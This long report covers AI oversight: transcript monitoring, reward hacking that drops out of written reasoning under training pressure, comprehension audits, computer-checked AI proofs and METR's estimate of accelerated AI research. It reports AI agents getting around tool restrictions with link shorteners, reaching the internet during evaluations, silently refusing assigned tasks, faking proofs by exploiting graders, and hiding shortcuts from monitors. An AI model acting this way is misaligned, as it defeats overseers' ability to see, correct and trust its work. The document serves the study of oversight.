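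This is a good reason to use AI reviewers, and perhaps to rely on them for ordinary bugs, which eventually make something crash. It is a weaker reason to rely on them for decisions like the one in the accounting case. In that case, the reviewing AI ran on the same model as the author and did not flag pursuing the score as a problem. If the author and reviewer share a mistaken idea of what people want, adding more copies of the same model as reviewers will only make the approval look more convincing.

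### What fifty transcripts can show

Anthropic also uses automated systems to watch its agents at work. IT之家 reports the company's figures for August 2026. One system checks actions before agents carry them out, and can block or change them. It blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts of their work for further checks each week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

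If people spent ten minutes on each of the 100,000 transcripts, the company would need more than 400 full-time readers. One person could read fifty in about a day at that speed, or in a little over a week at an hour each.

Someone who reads those 50 transcripts carefully can see some of the worst behaviour the system detected, judge whether it deserved such a high priority, and find out whether the agent did any damage. If several transcripts show agents getting around the same restriction, she can ask someone to fix the restriction or stop the project.

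But she cannot work out how common a problem is, because the 50 are not a random sample. She also cannot tell what the system overlooked. A week with nothing alarming could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor failed to recognise what they did. The 0.002 per cent could likewise result from good behaviour or a lenient monitor.

Reading a random sample of transcripts would help, but only to a limited extent. If she read 50 out of 100,000 and found no problems, she could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 6 per cent contained one, which could still mean more than 5,000 bad transcripts. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, she would have to read about 3,000 and find no problems.

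For rare but serious behaviour, a company would learn more by testing the monitor itself. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to subvert the research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, to see whether the company's normal oversight would catch it. Outsiders can test monitors too. METR has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents, playing the attacker to look for weaknesses.

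Automated searches can also find things that people never would. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) reports that the company's search found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by an outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. At a minute each, the 481 million transcripts would have taken one person about 4,000 working years to read. Anthropic knew what to search for because it had disclosed similar incidents earlier in the summer, but it would not have that advantage with a new kind of misbehaviour.

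In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gave less dramatic examples. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved the websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

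An agent can also cause trouble by not doing something, and a system that looks for dangerous actions may then have little to flag. Webull, an investment platform, carried a summary of an Anthropic report in which agents refused parts of a task they had been given, and the people in charge did not notice until a manual review three days later.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor more to check. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes using one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to monitor a stronger one, o3-mini, for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Monitoring could be far more effective when GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and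 outputs. This is encouraging because it suggests an overseer does not have to be as capable as the model it oversees.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the reasoning remains informative, and training can change that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore lose reward by admitting to a shortcut as well as by taking one. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

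The solutions from this run don't support the conclusion that the model was cheating much less, although anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought so. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning became about four times as common.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. The evidence comes from small training runs, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized run.

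A company can try to avoid the problem by never rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but this takes care. According to Webull, Anthropic found that reasoning had accidentally leaked into the calculation of rewards in at least 2.7 per cent of training episodes for two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic aims to bring this below 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows how much leakage it takes to change what a model writes.

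Silent shortcuts would also affect which transcripts people see. A monitor that relies partly on an agent's reasoning is less likely to rank a shortcut highly if the agent never mentions it, so the 50 transcripts could look better even if the agents were behaving worse.

### Examining people instead of code

Bodkin and colleagues propose to check whether anyone at the company still understands the work. Under their *comprehension audits*, the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to an independent auditor, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. An audit would go as follows:

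1. **Preparation.** Auditors with expert knowledge learn how the company's systems work and follow its research from inside.
2. **Selection.** They pick a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. It counts as one contribution even if it took hundreds of agent runs. They choose some at random and others because there are signs that nobody looked closely.
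3. **Notice.** The auditors study the work before telling the people responsible, who then get too little warning to learn it from scratch.
4. **Examination.** In a meeting of about ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them.
5. **Grading.** They pass, pass on conditions or fail. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer. A single critical gap is enough for a failure, as is a pattern of poor understanding in a central part of the work.
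6. **Consequences.** After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until someone has repaired the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

The examiners would expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They would not expect an explanation of why the trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the industry could give one. Similarly, doctors knew what was in aspirin but prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

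A change to the training recipe, like the one in the accounting case, is on the list of things to audit. An auditor would have asked the engineer what the "low-value data" was and why it was low in value. The engineer would have had no good answer, and the company would have had to hold back the model.

That depends on the auditors choosing her change. If people fail to understand a fraction *f* of contributions, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 99 per cent chance, auditors need 17 audits when *f* is 25 per cent and 90 when it is 5 per cent. Audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding but are likely to miss a single bad decision. If each of the engineer's forty daily changes counted as a separate contribution, 17 audits in a quarter would cover less than 1 per cent of her changes in that quarter.

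The prospect of an audit might have more effect than the audits themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. An engineer who knew she might have to explain any of her forty changes would have a reason to refuse some.

A pilot of at least 22 audits over three months would take a modest amount of time, about 1,000 hours for auditors and 150 for staff, not counting the auditors' initial training or the work of giving them access. Most of the staff time is for the meetings, which take four people ninety minutes each. The estimate leaves out a larger demand on time, which is for staff to understand what their agents had done before accepting it. In the ten-month project, this would mean keeping much of the two months of review that a manager in a hurry would like to cut.

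An audit could also make a scapegoat of the engineer, as in the accidents Elish studied. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by making understanding a collective duty and forbidding companies to discipline anyone over a poor result. The consequences fall on the organisation, which controls how many changes each person has to approve. The auditors would be a forum in Bovens's sense, able to ask questions and pass judgements that have consequences, provided that the company cannot choose or dismiss them. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access would find it harder to fail anyone.

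Passing an audit would not show that the research was safe or wise. Under the proposal, errors of scientific judgement lead to recommendations and don't count as failures of understanding, so a team that fully understood a bad idea could still pass. The standard would also stop a company from using a method that works but that nobody on its staff can explain. A company that accepted this limit could fall behind if its competitors did not, so Bodkin and colleagues want regulators eventually to require audits by accredited outsiders.

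So far this is only a proposal, and its authors describe the grading standards as immature. They also acknowledge that if a pilot found very few gaps, they could not tell from that result whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

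## Mathematics in 2026: proofs checked by computer and not yet understood

Mathematicians also received more AI-written work in 2026 than they could read, but a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof, so people can accept a result that nobody has read. AI developers mostly lack such a tool. AI has probably taken over more of the research in mathematics than in any other field, so mathematics is a good place to see how much control people keep over work that they can verify but don't yet understand.

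### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that whenever ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is either a negative even integer or has real part ½. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

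On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. By his own account, he steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem, and Claude then went far beyond what he could follow. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language, with no comments. There was no accompanying paper, and Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version that had run past 250,000 pages.

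A person reading the Lean code at ten seconds a line would need more than twenty working years to finish. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one program checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its main library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

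### What a proof checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with a small program called the kernel, which checks each step against a fixed set of rules. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice.

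The guarantee doesn't depend on who found the proof, or why. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, so a sceptic could have wondered about the timing. Nobody had to trust Anthropic or Claude to accept the theorem, but readers of the company's figures on automation have to trust its records and grading.

The kernel cannot tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

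1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and no other?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs a person. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3, but 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

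For the Riemann hypothesis, other people had already answered the first question. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, as part of the library Mathlib. Experts had vetted that statement, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the argument. Volunteers then used two separate tools to confirm that the code proved this statement.

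The fourth question was serious because Lean's kernel had contained a bug that could have let a false proof through, and at DeepMind's simulated conference agents had faked proofs by exploiting the grading program. The volunteers therefore ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept false proofs. The checkers worked on an exported copy, where any malicious code in the original files could not reach them.

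Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped check Anthropic's proof. This is less concerning than Claude grading its own share of the company's research, because the checkers are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same export.

Independent checking also takes computing power, and outsiders are less independent if they have to borrow it from the company they are checking. Before the Riemann proof, Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic, this took 11 days of largely autonomous work. When Buzzard tried to compile the code, his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

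### When the statement is hard to read

Many results have had less scrutiny. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems in them that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume so.

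Even a complete statement can be hard to check. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To understand what the code proves, a person has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult definitions. He writes that the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it.

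This inference is reasonable, since a careless error in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. But it is weaker than the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, and it depends on mathematicians already knowing what the true theorem should say. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven specialists in formal proof (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), favours a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warns that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

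### Correct and not understood

Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end when Maier wrote about it on 23 November. On the day of the release, the mathematician Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

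The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof in *After Math*. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to others and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because no one could construct an enormous logical proof without understanding its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible, and that a problem is really solved only when people have both kinds.

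A proof that people can understand is no better if its logic is unsound. On the same day as Alpöge's release, another mathematician released a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI by Alessandro Masullo. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours several people had reported problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models.

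Whether or not the Riemann hypothesis counts as solved, a certain answer is arguably worth having even if nobody can explain it. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them. But a checked proof gives them little help in choosing what to study next, which is a large part of directing research. Tao (2026) had made a similar point on Mastodon in September about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Solving it would make little practical difference to weather forecasting, for example. Much of the problem's value lay in the advances that work on it might produce, and an AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose.

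Understanding may come later. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels accepted it. Shorter code isn't necessarily clearer, and the edition Sernau meant for human readers has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein is also writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which the guide yet proves outright.

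Rubinstein is writing the guide with Claude and two other AI tools. Others are also using AI to understand AI's proofs. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, found the paper containing the proof "impossible to read" without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to state one of the key steps properly, and it did so by combining claims from all over the paper.

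AI can therefore help people catch up, but Lean does not check the explanations. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof published with it. Someone who read the written proof and knew that a computer had checked "the proof" could still be wrong about why the theorem is true. The engineer in the accounting case was in a similar position when she read the summary of the agent's change, except that no machine had checked the change.

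### Who answers for a theorem

OpenAI listed itself as the author of its October papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says it is highly unusual for a company to author a mathematical article. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field an explanation, including which steps are new, and that OpenAI did not provide one. Journals and conferences normally enforce this duty by rejecting papers that lack such an explanation. Rejection can keep a young mathematician from getting a job, a consequence OpenAI does not face.

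STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors answerable for their papers again. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools now let people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. For the 2027 meeting, every author must be human and take responsibility for the submission. Authors must also give their names, disclose substantial use of AI and let the conference post the paper publicly. No one may submit more than five papers.

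Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject even a technically strong paper for a poor talk, but don't require them to watch the talk. Authors may use AI to prepare it, and nobody interrupts them with questions, so some could just learn a script. The video is therefore easier to pass than a comprehension audit, but it takes far fewer resources to run.

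The previous two meetings had each received about 800 submissions. The organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. There might have been more without the rules, but a limit of five does not prevent a rise caused by many people submitting one or two papers each. The videos are more manageable than the papers. If one committee member watched each talk, each of the 99 members would watch about 17, which would take six to eight hours.

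Universities have the same difficulty when they hire. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by theory faculty that advises hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, with no limit on earlier ones. It also advises them to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands the works. The limit of three should discourage mass production more than STOC's limit does, because a fourth recent paper would not help the candidate. Many European funders and hiring committees already judge people on a few chosen papers, as Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*.

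Fortnow is more doubtful about disclosure. Once committees use statements about AI to judge how much a person contributed, people will word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly.

### What AI companies could copy

None of these rules for authors depends on formal proof, and the European committees apply theirs in every subject. An AI company could make a named person responsible for each important change, have that person explain it, and limit how many changes one person may approve. With a limit of five a day instead of forty, the engineer in the accounting case would have had eight times as long for each change. Companies would find it harder to copy public posting, because they keep their training methods secret, but they could show the changes to an outside auditor. A company also can't impose its limit on competitors, while a conference can apply one to all authors at once.

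Companies could also copy part of the checking procedure by having people uninvolved in the work decide beforehand what would count as success, as Loeffler and Stoll in effect did. Outsiders could then repeat the measurements with tools that the company did not write. But even very good tests cover only the cases they include, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis covers all of the zeta function's infinitely many zeros.

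Mathematicians can accept a computer-checked proof without trusting whoever produced it, but AI companies cannot accept AI research in the same way. A machine needs an exact statement to check the work against, and there is none for "a capable and safe successor model". Someone could try to write one, but they would have to define harm and honesty, among much else. Even for finite simple groups, where mathematicians agree on what the term means, the definitions took thousands of lines that hardly anyone has checked.

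Some parts of AI development can be stated exactly. In principle, a company could demand a formal proof that a faster version of a program always gives the same output as the old one, or that an agent can never reach a certain file. Many other parts can only be scored. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

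That would fit Lermen's view that AI capabilities will improve faster than alignment. Either way, companies have no grounds for waiting as patiently as mathematicians do for an explanation. Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis now and wait years for a good explanation, because the proof already rules out exceptions. A company that releases a model after testing it in a sample of situations still needs someone to judge how it will behave in others.

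## METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluation group, studied Anthropic's internal records to find out how much faster the company's models were improving than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI. One of Anthropic's existing rules depended on the answer.

### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's own set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. One threshold in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026 concerns the speed of research. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

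1. The company observes or expects that its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The plausible cause is AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing or other inputs.

Anthropic does not need to be certain of either condition, which suits a threshold that METR calls an early warning. A doubling matters for safety because it halves the time researchers have to find the faults in one model before the next replaces it, assuming each new model improves on the last by as much as before.

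Until February 2026, this policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company then replaced the pledge with more flexible responses. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

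Crossing the doubling threshold therefore does not automatically oblige Anthropic to stop training. Its remaining duty is mainly to explain itself. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and the policy has rules on what goes in them, what the company may redact and how outside reviewers get access. The executive's point has some merit, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. But without a fixed consequence, the decision on what to do next stays with people who have strong reasons to continue.

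Anthropic can also revise the threshold. According to its log of policy changes, it published a clearer definition in April after readers pointed out that the wording about doubling could be improved. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report.

OpenAI and Google have set comparable thresholds at different points. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved its "critical" level for changes such as producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to progress accelerating substantially from historical rates, without giving a number. Research at 1.9 times its old pace would be almost at Anthropic's threshold, far short of OpenAI's critical level and arguably past Google's.

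### What Anthropic reported from February to November

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

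METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because more evidence had come in since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and its own monitoring for signs of acceleration. So Anthropic was probably right in February, but the public had no good way to tell.

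By August the speed of research had become the main issue. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration. The company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model from customers does not by itself slow research, because staff can still use it.

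In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

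Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is eleven days of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but was much firmer than the conclusion the company had reached in private.

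Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same week, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

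The two statements are closer than they look, because expecting a doubling is enough to meet the first condition. A company that thinks it may be about to meet the threshold is therefore already near it. But the rule depends on what Anthropic observes or expects, so METR's disagreement does not trigger anything.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR worked on its study from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It also reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

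METR called its access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. This was a lot of material for a team that spent about six person-months in total.

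The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It estimated an acceleration factor (the new rate divided by the old one) of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year of research brings as much improvement on the index as 1.9 years did before, or about 23 months. METR also tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives the results, which translate into months as follows:

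| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95 per cent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| With all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |

A speedup of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing has changed, while a speedup of 2.9 would put Anthropic well past its threshold. The choice of method therefore matters about as much as the statistical uncertainty.

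METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the other companies' scores less reliable. Whether Anthropic is near the threshold depends in part on which explanation is correct.

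METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. It covers March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's staff had been using coding agents for months by the end of that period. If AI was already speeding up research then, the true acceleration since before AI is larger than 1.9. But the policy refers to the fastest rate Anthropic sustained, which may have been higher than the average over METR's period, and a higher baseline would give a smaller factor.

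Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that progress on the index may not carry over to broader, less well-defined work and that overfitting to benchmarks could have raised the estimate.

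The invented accounting company is an extreme example of the second problem, because an index based on its model's scores would have recorded the agent's harmful change as faster progress.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues used when they shortened their forecasts. If the overall pace is anywhere in METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.6.

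The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, not a measurement. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the speedup.

METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently. If that is right, people were still making or at least supervising the most important decisions while the pace of research roughly doubled. This is consistent with Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude led about a quarter of the work in August and did none of it fully autonomously. Research can evidently speed up a great deal before anyone hands the largest tasks to AI, as METR had pointed out in February.

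Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that research sped up but thinks that METR gives AI too much of the credit. He borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on the Mythos survey:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Researchers come up with ideas and write the code, then use computing power to test them. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. If AI quadruples the labour and the company quadruples the computing power, progress is four times as fast, whereas the extra labour alone would have made it only about 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

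METR's confidence about training does not obviously answer Tadepalli's point, which is about the computing that researchers use for experiments. A better reply is that Anthropic would have bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, so AI is still the indirect cause. This may well be how the company behaves. But Anthropic's second condition distinguishes automation from growth in computing, and the company could cite that distinction to argue that it had not crossed the threshold. If AI causes half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.45 times the old one.

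### Cotra's reading and the more cautious ones

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study and has not seen the unredacted report. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She also argues that a doubling of overall progress is a much bigger change than it sounds, because it requires researchers' work to speed up far more than twofold.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods start improving faster, all of the extra progress has to come from them. To double the overall rate of progress, methods must improve three times as fast if they normally account for half of progress, or two and a half times as fast if they normally account for two-thirds. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.

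Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times as much labour.

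Cotra notes that her figure fits what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls on the company's Slack, estimates of the speedup reached 12 times in October, compared with a median of about four in the March survey of research staff. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. Cotra also derives her figure from a doubling of overall progress, so it isn't separate evidence of that doubling. If overall progress had sped up only 1.4 times, and methods normally supply half of progress, the same calculation would give a labour speedup of about three times.

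Cotra worries mainly that the speedup will compound, and she writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup due to AI is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Both conclusions depend on the acceleration continuing to grow, so they don't follow from METR's factor of 1.9 alone, which is an average over about a year.

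LessWrong user dprkay (2026) questioned whether growth had been steady and, in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. METR had ruled out a single jump with no change of pace, but the scores also fitted a jump when the first Mythos model arrived, followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep as the old one. On this reading, part of the 1.9 figure would come from a jump that need not recur.

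dprkay's own guess is that the pace has recently reached about twice the old one but was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. This is less reassuring than it first appears, because a pace that has only just doubled is still rising. dprkay also mentions that the error bars are very large and that the pattern could be noise.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped with Mythos but otherwise continued as before. METR's scores for internal models make that much harder to believe, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Some of the best evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore comes from models the public cannot test.

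A sceptic can also doubt that we can learn much about research from benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on an index like Anthropic's with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of the real tasks their models can complete. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the task lengths estimated from the index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

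This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy, real work. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because a measure that is consistently far too high can still correctly show that progress has sped up. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts had predicted. But neither company's data concern Anthropic, and METR based its judgement partly on internal evidence other than the index. Almost nobody outside METR and Anthropic can judge how strong that evidence is.

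### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report and decline requests for data, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

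Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI are among the missing parts. According to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, and readers would need it to judge whether the acceleration will continue. In one interview excerpt that dprkay quotes, an Anthropic researcher favours an explanation other than AI, but the explanation is redacted: "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

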